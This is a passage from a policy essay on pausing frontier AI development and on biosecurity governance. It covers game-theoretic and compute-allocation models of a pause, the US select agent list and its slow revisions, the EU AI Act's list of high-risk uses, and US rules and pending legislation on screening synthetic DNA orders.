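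He describes the costs as relatively small but doesn't estimate them, and they vary widely. Reporting imposes little burden. Restricting who can buy chips affects businesses and universities immediately, and export controls can harm the diplomacy that an agreement would require. He argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That is a good reason to start with the least burdensome measures, but it doesn't help decide how much burden to accept, since it would apply equally in any year.

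### When a country gains by stopping

Critics often assume that a country would be foolish to pause, whatever its rivals did. Roussel and colleagues test this with a model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of the technology, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm *C*, which can be greater than 1.

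A state that races gains speed but accepts a risk *r* of catastrophe if it wins. The authors set *r* at 15%, drawing on surveys of AI researchers. Another quantity, *σ*, represents technological uncertainty, and a high value means that a lead in capability counts for less. Let *p* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

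*C* > (*Wp*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) − 1,

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

*C* > ((1 − *r*)*Wp*/*r*)(e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1) − 1.

If the states are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. When losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. When it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. The model does not include inspectors, but they would matter most in this middle range, because a state that could see its rival had paused would have no reason to resume racing.

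Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 reduces the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. If the leader has a large lead, with a 95% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it prefers to pause at any positive *C*, but the other state joins only if *C* is above about 3.9. Below that, the leader pauses and the other state tries to overtake it.

The result depends on a generous definition of a pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and its victory carries no risk, so the pause resembles slow and perfectly careful development more than a halt. The states also choose only once, agree on the size of *C*, and never build a second superintelligence after the first. The paper acknowledges most of these simplifications.

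Roussel and colleagues also think that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls and official measures such as several countries' safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not whether any government's estimate of *C* is above or below 1.6. The American executive order they cite is also no longer in force. The paper works better as a rebuttal of the claim that racing is always rational than as a forecast of a moratorium. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

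### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

Regulators may want to promise both that the danger will stay below a certain level and that AI development won't fall too far behind. Gan asks when they can keep both promises. He models a single AI company that divides its compute among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. In the model, the regulator has to choose its rule before anyone knows how productive safety research will be.

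Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, development takes 18 months from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The regulator will accept up to 12 months of delay, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Development between those two points can therefore take up to 30 months.

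Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times to close that gap. If the company put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, even 30 months spent only on safety would not be enough, and it would be impossible to keep both promises under any rule.

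Gan's preferred policy is to learn first and develop afterwards. The company begins with safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule some months late. Its compute doubles every six months, so after a year it can do the originally planned research with an eighth of its total compute instead of half. Much of the rest can go into more safety work. This policy is close to the best possible, since the productivity it needs is at most 21% above the minimum for any policy.

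At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they lose all of it in the first two years, and it's hard to imagine a company or its investors volunteering for that. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in his main scenario, 7.5 months of learning is enough and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%.

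Fixed allocations of compute, such as the 70% and 25% minimums, determine how long development will take but let the danger vary with the success of safety research, whereas a ceiling on risk limits the danger and lets the delay vary. In theory a ceiling is closer to what the public wants, but auditors can count compute, while nobody can reliably measure a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe. For a first attempt, the allocation rule is the better choice because a regulator could tell whether companies were obeying it. The regulator would also have to start the pause before the danger passed the ceiling, because a later pause couldn't undo the breach.

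All these results rest on invented or estimated values, and the rival is modelled only as a deadline. The 57% requirement is still a useful warning that the time gained by a pause can be worth very little if safety research is slow.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals won't stop. After the October 2025 statement, the American Enterprise Institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company investing more than $53 billion in a plan for superintelligence. It warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report.

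The AI Futures Project replies that the United States leads by about four to eight months, and that part of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods. It therefore thinks China would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped. American companies also have poor security, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also considers the American lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

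The reply supports a short slowdown but not a long halt by one country. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) considers it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position. An international agreement could last for years, but companies might accumulate chips that they can't use for training. If the agreement collapsed, they could use them all for development at once.

Efficiency gains are a more technical problem. According to estimates in Barnett, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a training run that now takes a small cluster 116 days would take about 13 days at the lower rate and 46 minutes at the higher one. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold and lower it whenever a new model matches an older one with less compute. This keeps the rule up to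 date, but a lower threshold means monitoring more clusters, including smaller ones. Barnett expects that a halt lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research. These limits are the least developed part of the plan and perhaps the hardest to reconcile with academic freedom.

A halt would also cause deaths if better AI would have produced cures sooner. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a halt reply that people could keep using existing models, which already do much useful work. This reply covers only the benefits that existing models can deliver. Whether the delay is worthwhile then depends on how much danger it removes, which Gan treats as unknown.

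Monitoring also gives power to whoever does it. The hardware that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could include a remote shutdown for large clusters, and a government might use that shutdown against a critic or a competitor. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down raises a similar worry, because it can look very much like a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse".

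The AI Futures Project partly addresses the risk of favouritism by comparing its own rules. A compute limit applies to every company equally, so favouritism is fairly easy to spot, whereas a risk limit depends on assessors' judgement, which a government could skew against a company it disliked. At the international level, the Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends giving the authority to restrict dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. A broader body would be harder for one country to capture, but probably slower to act when it found a violation.

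### What to build before a pause

In biology, governments can pause work first and design a new instrument during the pause. A worldwide AI halt would mostly reverse that order, because other countries would lack good reason to comply until its supporters had chip registers, monitoring equipment and inspectors. A national pause would need less preparation because it could begin with auditors and penalties, but it would gain only about a year unless other countries joined.

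Low-cost steps can come first. The AI Futures Project suggests testing a safety-research minimum of 5 to 20% now, so that auditors can learn how to check it before much depends on their checks. Its members disagree about whether to slow development sharply today, but all support a trial. Work on tamper-resistant monitoring should probably start at the same time, because it will take longest and an international halt would be ruinously expensive without such monitoring.

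*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from a more sceptical position. It finds good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards automated AI research, but much less certainty about how much this will accelerate AI or how dangerous it will be. It still recommends some preparation, including work with China on verification measures through the two countries' existing AI dialogue.

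One of its reasons is that frightened politicians may otherwise adopt poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. A county can enforce such a ban without a new instrument because it issues the building permits. But the ban would also stop data centres that only serve customers, and it would not affect a training run on chips a company already owns.

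## Drawing up a hazard list and keeping it current

A county can enforce a halt on data centres partly because everyone can recognise a data centre. Hazard lists also depend on people being able to recognise what is listed. The history of the American select agent list, which dates from 1996, shows that it can take a long time to add a known hazard or remove a minor one.

### How the select agent list works

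In 1995 an American microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria after misrepresenting the reasons for the purchase, and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. At the time, laboratories that exchanged dangerous human pathogens did not have to register with anyone (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023). Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous agents and register the laboratories that transferred them.

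The first list had 46 entries. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the rules to possession and use, and gave the agriculture department similar powers over animal and plant diseases. The list had grown to 79 entries by 2008, according to *Trimming tiers* (2025), a Georgetown University study of the list. In response to a presidential order, officials cut it to 66 in 2012 and created a stricter category, Tier 1, for the agents most open to catastrophic misuse.

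*HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025), the Federal Select Agent Program's list, now has 63 entries. Of these, 36 threaten human health, 13 threaten animals and six threaten plants, while HHS and USDA share responsibility for the other eight. Fifteen entries are in Tier 1, including anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease.

Under a 2002 law, the health secretary must consider four things before listing an agent: what exposure does to people, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches them, whether vaccines and treatments work, and anything else the secretary considers appropriate, such as the needs of children. The law sets no threshold, so officials weigh these case by case. HHS explained its latest decisions in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). It left four hantaviruses off the list because they rarely spread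 between people and are difficult to grow in a laboratory. It moved Nipah virus, which kills 40% to 100% of the people it infects, up to Tier 1, although nine of the ten comments on that proposal opposed it.

A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register, name an official responsible for compliance, and write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. It must also train its staff, keep records and promptly report any theft, loss or release. The FBI runs background checks on everyone who will have access. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and violations can lead to suspension, fines or prosecution. For a Tier 1 agent, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, install intrusion detection and extra barriers, and brief staff every year on insider threats.

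In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and carried out 196 inspections. It had 8,902 active personal clearances and refused access to 18 people.

The rules also specify what each entry covers. A researcher can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin before the rules apply, but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin. Under the HHS regulation, a laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded, and the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence. Killed microbes are exempt, so it is important to confirm that they are dead. In 2015 the Defense Department was found to have sent out anthrax samples that might still have been alive, and HHS responded by requiring laboratories to use a validated method of killing microbes and to test the result.

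Since 2003 the programme has recorded no confirmed thefts from registered laboratories and no deaths among their workers. By 2023 laboratories had reported almost 3,600 releases, three of which made a worker ill. This is a good record, but it covers only registered laboratories, and nobody knows what would have happened without the rules. *Trimming tiers* points out that the government has no way to measure how much the rules reduce risk.

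### When a list is the right tool

Smallpox virus is well suited to a hazard list because scientists know what it does, laboratories can identify it, and neither its name nor its danger is likely to change soon. Anyone who could go to prison for keeping it also needs to know exactly what the law forbids. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), who criticize lists in *Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists*, still call them an "excellent tool" for controlling access to whole organisms and consider them necessary for export controls and for laws that make possession a crime.

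An entry on a hazard list can only be as precise as the tests that laboratories have. After the World Health Organization recommended a new name for the disease monkeypox, HHS proposed renaming its entry for the virus "Mpox virus (clade I)", which would have named only one branch of the virus. HHS had excluded the other branch, clade II, in 2012 because it judged it not dangerous enough to regulate. It kept the broader name because the tests in general use often couldn't tell the branches apart. A sample of unknown type therefore counts as a select agent until someone shows that it is clade II.

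Regulators can also put an agent in a higher tier than its risk warrants in order to keep the rules clear. HHS concluded that botulinum toxin met the standard for Tier 1 but that the bacteria that produce it did not. It kept both in Tier 1 because laboratories that handled them together would have struggled to work out which rules applied at each step of an experiment. That seems sensible, but it means that an agent's tier doesn't depend only on how dangerous it is.

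### Hazards that names miss

Most biosecurity lists are taxonomic, meaning they name species or groups of related organisms. Millett and colleagues object that the danger comes from what an organism does, and that its name is only a proxy for this. The proxy worked fairly well when people handled whole microbes from nature, but it works less well now that laboratories routinely move parts between organisms and can design proteins with no natural source.

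Most strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* are harmless, but one carries genetic material similar to that of the anthrax bacterium and causes a similar disease. Researchers identified it in 2010. The United States added it to the select agent list six years later, and Millett and colleagues found that many other control lists still omitted it in 2023.

A more surprising gap is H2N2, the influenza strain that caused the 1957 pandemic. The only influenza viruses on the American list are the reconstructed 1918 virus and avian influenza. When a member of the public asked HHS why H2N2 was missing, the department replied that it uses specific criteria and consults experts, but did not explain how it had applied those criteria to H2N2. The July 2026 policy, which defines dangerous research by seven outcomes, could now stop a federally funded experiment to make H2N2 more transmissible, but it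 would not require a laboratory to register stored samples of the virus.

A name can also cover too much. The Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls, lists "SARS-related coronaviruses". Read literally, that includes the virus that causes COVID-19, so the listing could have restricted access to a virus that was already spreading everywhere and that researchers urgently needed to study. The American government clarified its own rule, but the Australia Group did not clarify its common list.

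Viruses assembled from several sources are even harder to name. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* gives the example of a virus built from related strains that might count as measles, rinderpest or canine distemper. American guidance calls for careful review when a laboratory combines select agent genes with others from the same virus family. If the parts come from different families, the list may not cover the resulting virus at all.

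Officials can get around some of this by describing a hazard instead of naming a species. Entry 20 on the HHS list covers any virus made by deliberately adding the original SARS virus's virulence factors to the COVID-19 virus. According to *Trimming tiers*, nobody has documented such a virus. So officials can list a hazard before anyone has documented it, but only if someone has thought of it.

Millett and colleagues suggest several ways to improve hazard lists. Regulators could identify each organism by its number in a standard database, which would settle many arguments about names. They could also state whether a list is exhaustive or only gives examples, and record the reason for each entry. Recording the reasons is probably the most valuable change, since anyone could then ask which unlisted microbes meet the same description. But a detailed public explanation of why an organism is dangerous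 might help someone who wants to misuse it.

People may also conclude that whatever is missing from the list is safe. This complaint is plausible but has less evidence behind it than the others. Millett and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of life scientists who said their work had dual-use potential, meaning that someone could use it to cause harm. More than two thirds of them did work that would fall outside a later federal policy, which applied only to certain experiments on listed pathogens. The survey shows how much a list can leave out, but not that the omission reassured anyone, and these scientists had noticed the danger without using a list.

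### Ten years to remove three bacteria

Three species of *Brucella* cause brucellosis, a disease of livestock and wildlife that people can catch. It rarely kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics can treat it. In February 2015 HHS asked the public whether it should take these species off the list, and in January 2016 it proposed doing so. A year later it decided not to finalise the change "at this time" (Federal Register, 2017).

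HHS asked for comments again in March 2020. Of the 335 comments it received, 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two favoured keeping them. An advisory committee discussed the comments at seven meetings that year. HHS published a new proposal in January 2024. Nobody objected, and the removal took effect in January 2025, almost ten years after the first request for comments.

The delay mattered because it affected many laboratories. In 2024 the three species were the agents for which the most institutions were registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the HHS agency that runs most of the programme. Commenters complained that the restrictions had hindered work on better diagnostic tests and on vaccines for wildlife, and had discouraged people from entering the field. The lack of better tests also harmed ranchers, because the existing ones sometimes gave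 false positives.

The 2015 notice had raised the same question about three other bacteria, including a strain of anthrax once used in vaccines, and all three are still listed. The latest revision removed two more agents, African horse sickness virus and a crop disease, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Agents can be removed, but the process is slow even when nearly everyone agrees.

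Additions can be much faster. HHS listed the anthrax-like *B. cereus* through an interim final rule, which lets an agency impose a requirement before it finishes consulting. It followed a similar sequence for the combined SARS viruses, listing them in November 2021 and publishing its final rule in March 2023.

Some of this asymmetry makes sense, because failing to list a pandemic virus could do far more harm than listing a minor one for too long. But officials also have a personal reason for caution. If they remove an agent and somebody misuses it, people will know who made the decision, whereas officials are unlikely to lose their jobs if the burden of listing deters research and delays a vaccine.

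### What *Trimming tiers* found

The Georgetown researchers wanted to know what distinguishes Tier 1 agents from the rest, since the government publishes criteria for adding agents but no clear steps for downgrading or removing them. They reviewed the literature on every listed agent. They picked seven of the 20 criteria officials used in 2012, covering vaccines, treatments, transmission and mortality, and added the type of agent, the hosts it affects and whether anyone had tried to make it into a weapon.

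For yes-or-no characteristics, they calculated odds ratios and counted a ratio of 3 or more as a real difference. For example, treatments exist for 11 of the 15 Tier 1 agents and 6 of the other 48. The odds are 11 to 4 for the first group and 6 to 42 for the second, which gives an odds ratio of 19.25. The paper describes this as "19.25 times more likely", which is an overstatement. The percentages are 73% and 12.5%, so treatments are about six times as common among Tier 1 agents, which is still a very large difference.

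| Characteristic | Tier 1 | Other listed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine developed | 73% | 38% |
| Vaccine available in quantity | 40% | 15% |
| Treatment available | 73% | 12.5% |
| Spreads between hosts | 53% | 56% |
| Average mortality if untreated | 48% | 24% |
| Past attempts to weaponise it | 80% | 52% |

The agents under the tightest control are thus the ones that doctors are best equipped to treat, probably because governments spent money on countermeasures for the agents they feared most. Oddly, these countermeasures have not led officials to downgrade any agent. Officials have changed Tier 1 only twice since 2012, both times by adding an agent. *Trimming tiers* suggests that a history of weapons research may keep agents in Tier 1, and gives plague as an example of a disease that modern sanitation and medicine handle well.

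The study can't establish what officials were thinking. Tier 1 has only 15 members, the researchers chose which criteria to examine, and public information about weapons programmes is incomplete. Their definition of an effective treatment is also generous, since a treatment only has to lower mortality by 5%.

One proposal is to set a target for each important criterion, such as a better vaccine or firmer evidence that the infectious dose is high. Officials would consider moving an agent out of Tier 1 once it met one target, and consider removing it from the list once it met three. Research funders could then support work towards the targets. The proposal is modeled on the American endangered species list, where listing a species is a call to reduce the threat to it, and the criteria for removing a species are the same as those for adding one.

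The numbers look arbitrary, and three modest improvements might not make up for one severe remaining danger. A skilled attacker could also engineer a strain that resists the new drug. But the general idea is sound, and it resembles the exit condition of a well-written pause. When officials add an agent, they could record what would justify removing it, and be required to respond publicly once someone shows that those conditions have been met.

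### The price of being listed

If restrictions make research on an agent much more expensive, fewer people will develop the vaccines and treatments that could justify removing it from the list. In 2010, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues looked for this effect in the published research on anthrax and Ebola (*Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*). The field grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and newcomers. But the number of papers per dollar fell sharply, as a comparison with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium, helps to show. A later review, *Pathogen Security*, reports the figures.

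| Papers per $1 million | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Expected if it had followed the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | – |

The last column applies the comparison's fall of about 35% to anthrax and Ebola research. On that basis, anthrax research produced roughly a quarter of the papers expected for its funding, and Ebola research about two thirds.

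The select agent rules can't explain all of this. As *Pathogen Security* points out, the study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing. Funding also rose sharply after the anthrax attacks, and some of it probably paid for secure buildings and long projects that produced few papers. A list most likely raises the cost of research, but these figures are too rough to show by how much.

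The number of registered institutions has fallen from 521 at the end of 2003 to 230, while the number of approved people has risen from 7,636 to 8,902. The average institution therefore has about 39 approved people, up from 15. Security is easier to manage at fewer sites, but a small laboratory with a good idea for research on a listed microbe may decide that the paperwork isn't worth it and study something else.

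### How far a list falls behind

A backlog of unlisted hazards can build up quickly between revisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists recognise six new hazards a year, and that officials begin a revision every two years, which takes a further year to come into force. On average, a new hazard is recognised one year before the next revision begins and is listed two years after it was recognised. At six a year, an average of 12 known hazards are therefore unlisted at any time. The number falls to six when a revision takes effect and rises to 18 just before the next one does.

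| Arrangement | Average wait | Known hazards unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Revision begins every two years and takes a year | 2 years | 12 |
| Revision begins every year and takes a year | 1.5 years | 9 |
| Revision begins every two years and takes three months | 1.25 years | 7.5 |
| Provisional listing a month after recognition | 1 month | 0.5 |

Speeding up the ordinary process helps a bit, but a provisional listing almost eliminates the backlog because a hazard can be listed before all the other decisions in the revision are made.

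The first row also understates the backlog under American practice. The law calls for a review at least every two years, but under the agriculture department's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the two years run from the end of one review to the start of the next. If each revision takes a year, a new one begins every three years, and the average backlog rises to 15. The latest HHS revision took four years and ten months from its first public notice. If every revision took that long and officials had no faster way to add hazards, about 50 known hazards would be missing from the list.

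Provisional listing also adds unnecessary entries. If officials list nine suspected hazards a year to catch the six real ones, and the three false alarms stay until an ordinary revision removes them about two years later, the list will contain about six unnecessary entries at any time. Having entries expire automatically after one year, unless officials confirm them, would halve that number.

A fast procedure also needs somebody to start it. The United States already had the interim rule when researchers identified the anthrax-like *B. cereus*, but listing it still took six years. Millett and colleagues suggest agreeing on triggers in advance. For instance, a virus might be listed automatically if tests showed that it binds strongly to human cells and that people have no existing immunity. No trigger can help with a hazard that nobody has recognised, and the calculation leaves out such hazards.

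### The EU's list of high-risk AI uses

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists uses rather than things. Annex III names high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. One listed use is ranking job applicants. A company that sells a system for a listed use must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

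A list of uses suits AI better than a list of models, because a model's name may be out of date within months, while a category such as hiring stays current. Such a list works less well for general-purpose systems, which have no single use. The Act deals with this partly by shifting duties. An employer who turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can take on the responsibilities of a high-risk system's supplier.

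The European Commission must consider once a year whether to change the list. It can add a use by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The new use must pose at least as much risk as those already listed and fall within one of the list's eight areas. Adding a ninth area would take ordinary legislation, so the Commission can act fairly quickly on a new hazard in policing or education, but not on one outside the eight areas.

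The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that this doesn't lower the overall level of protection in EU law. This test is fairly general, but it is at least published. An individual listed system is also exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Because this exemption depends on a system's function, the eight headings give companies less certainty than they appear to.

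The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The technical standards for compliance were not ready. By December 2027 the list will be more than three years old, and no company will yet have had to follow the high-risk rules for anything on it. The select agent programme shows how much a list depends on the registration, inspection and guidance around it, and the EU wrote its list well before it had finished these supporting measures.

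### Certainty against coverage

In 2024 a commenter told HHS that a list was no longer adequate for engineered and unknown threats, and urged it to adopt a tiered, risk-based programme. HHS replied in the Federal Register that the law requires it to maintain a list. HHS could add more tiers, but only Congress could let it replace the list with a function-based rule.

Congress would be unwise to adopt a function-based rule for the select agent programme. Inspectors need to know what to look for in a freezer, the FBI needs to know whom to check, and a court needs to know what the defendant was forbidden to have. A function-based rule would leave them all arguing about what a microbe might do. Millett and colleagues, who want more use of such rules, acknowledge that existing ones have caused trouble. Governments and companies disagree, for instance, about which genes "endow or enhance pathogenicity"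 under export controls. Nearly 70% of the virulence factors in disease-causing bacteria also occur in harmless ones, so finding one in a sample is weak evidence that the sample contains a pathogen.

A function-based rule is more useful where the hazard may be new and a reviewer can assess the work before it starts. iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, used to require prior approval only for particular organisms and parts. Since 2019 it has also required approval for certain activities, such as anything likely to spread a genetic change through a population by biasing inheritance. The organisers have revised the definitions with experience. These can be somewhat vague because a team that is unsure can ask, and the worst result is usually a delay.

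The penalty is therefore a good guide to the choice. If a mistake can lead to prosecution, a list is fairer because people should be able to look up what is covered. Regulators can cover more when the only consequence is a review. Most governments will want both for the same technology, with a list of known hazards and a duty to seek advice about anything else that might do comparable harm.

The two can also improve each other. If reviewers decide that an unlisted virus falls under a function-based rule and publish the decision with any dangerous detail removed, other laboratories can look it up and officials have a candidate for provisional listing. Reviewers should also publish decisions that a virus is harmless, so that other laboratories know they can go ahead. The proposed list of DNA sequences of concern would need similar decisions, since a short stretch of DNA is even harder to judge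 by the name of its source organism.

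## Building a new instrument: screening DNA orders and grading pathogen data

A list of dangerous DNA sequences is useful only if somebody checks orders against it. In gene synthesis screening, a company that makes DNA or RNA to order compares each sequence with known dangerous ones and confirms that the customer is genuine before shipping. Private companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, but Congress has not yet passed a law requiring anyone to use it.

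### Why check the order

Scientists can design a DNA sequence on a computer and order it from a company. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus this way, from chemicals, and the potential for misuse became obvious, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Four years later a federal advisory board recommended focusing on the point where companies supply DNA to customers, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

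A DNA order is a good control point because it is the step where a design starts to become physical material. The supplier already has the sequence and a delivery address, and it can refuse to ship. There are also far fewer suppliers than laboratories, so a government has fewer organizations to supervise.

When the software finds a match, a person checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for, since a university developing a vaccine may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The company can then fill the order, ask for more information, refuse the order, or report it to the authorities.

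Screening can't prevent every misuse of biology. Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins immunologist who criticised the July policy on dangerous research, considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of coverage in Science, reports that she would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural epidemics too (王, 2026).

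### From advice to a condition of funding

In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which wrote a common screening protocol so that a customer refused by one member could not simply try another. The government followed in 2010, when HHS issued voluntary guidance. The October 2023 revision, HHS (2023), recommended that screening eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not it came from a listed organism.

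Seventeen days later, President Biden ordered agencies to make screening a condition of research funding, as *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* describes. The White House published the resulting framework in April 2024. It put the duty on buyers by requiring laboratories with federal grants to get their synthetic DNA from companies that screened. The requirement had wide reach because about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, according to estimates cited in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

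The framework had two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) against lists of controlled organisms and toxins. From October 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, screen for dangerous functions as well as listed organisms, and look for orders that were worrying only in combination.

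The second stage never took effect. The executive order of May 2025 that halted gain-of-function research also gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In the meantime companies had to guess which standard to build for. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* pointed out in May 2026 that gaps in existing guidance had already led to uneven practice.

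The new policy is much stricter about proof. Suppliers must use a screening tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. They also have to check that customers are legitimate, tell the authorities about suspicious orders, and hold on to their records for a minimum of eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run mock attacks to test both tools and suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

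The policy covers only buyers with federal life-science funding. A supplier that serves both these buyers and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

### What the Senate bill would add

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would close most of this gap. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both were still pending in mid-November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. S. 3741 appears not to have advanced by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January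 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Section 4 of the bill gives the Commerce Department one year to write binding regulations. Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to customers in the United States, or sells the machines that make it, would have to screen for every sequence on an official list and verify that customers are legitimate.

Companies would also need a way to send information about possibly dangerous orders to a shared mechanism, run by the department or by an independent organisation it chose. The mechanism would look for related orders spread across several suppliers, a pattern no single company can see. It would have to protect customers' privacy, since a drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on.

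The department would maintain the list, and anyone could suggest changes. A fast procedure would add new sequences provisionally, and software might scan the scientific literature for candidates.

Auditors would check that companies had examined orders and customers properly, and would send test orders at random intervals. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Established universities could get a faster review, and orders for clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks, to limit the burden. The department would help companies with ambiguous results.

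| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or the machines to customers in the United States |
| Shortest sequence checked | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Must refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised | Makers and resellers must screen, by methods the department would settle |
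| Penalties | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation |
| Review of the rules | At least every four years | At least every two years |

For most suppliers, the fines would matter less than losing approved status, because the bill also bars anyone who receives federal money from buying from a supplier that doesn't comply. The American market for synthetic DNA was worth about $1.6 billion in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026). A company with 1% of that market would have sales of $16 million. If three quarters of those sales were to federally funded customers, exclusion would cost the company $12 million a year, or 16 times the maximum fine for an organisation. A supplier with no federally funded customers, which the current policy misses,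 would face only the fine and a possible court order.

The text needs another edit. Its enforcement clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist, and it penalises suppliers that fail to screen but not federally funded buyers who order from them.

### Rules, software and people

Section 4 combines regulatory parts (duties and penalties), technical parts (screening tools, the shared mechanism and the standards for testing them) and organisational parts (auditors, the people who maintain the list, and staff who help with difficult orders).

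After 2010, DNA synthesis companies had good screening software but no duty to use it. Responsible companies paid to screen their orders, while competitors that didn't screen saved the money. Anemone Franz, a biosecurity researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in the Washington Examiner that requiring every company to screen would remove this disadvantage.

A legal duty to screen would achieve little without tested software, because a company could buy the cheapest product on the market and truthfully report that it screens. NIST's tests are meant to identify software that screens poorly. Even excellent software only raises an alert. Someone still has to decide whether the order is legitimate, government officials have to act on reports, and someone has to keep the hazard list up to date.

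The organisational parts are the easiest to neglect because they need money every year. NIST's duties under the November policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who considers the policy real progress, told Science that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. S. 3741 authorises no specific sum. In July the House passed a narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50. It has been with a Senate committee since 21 July.

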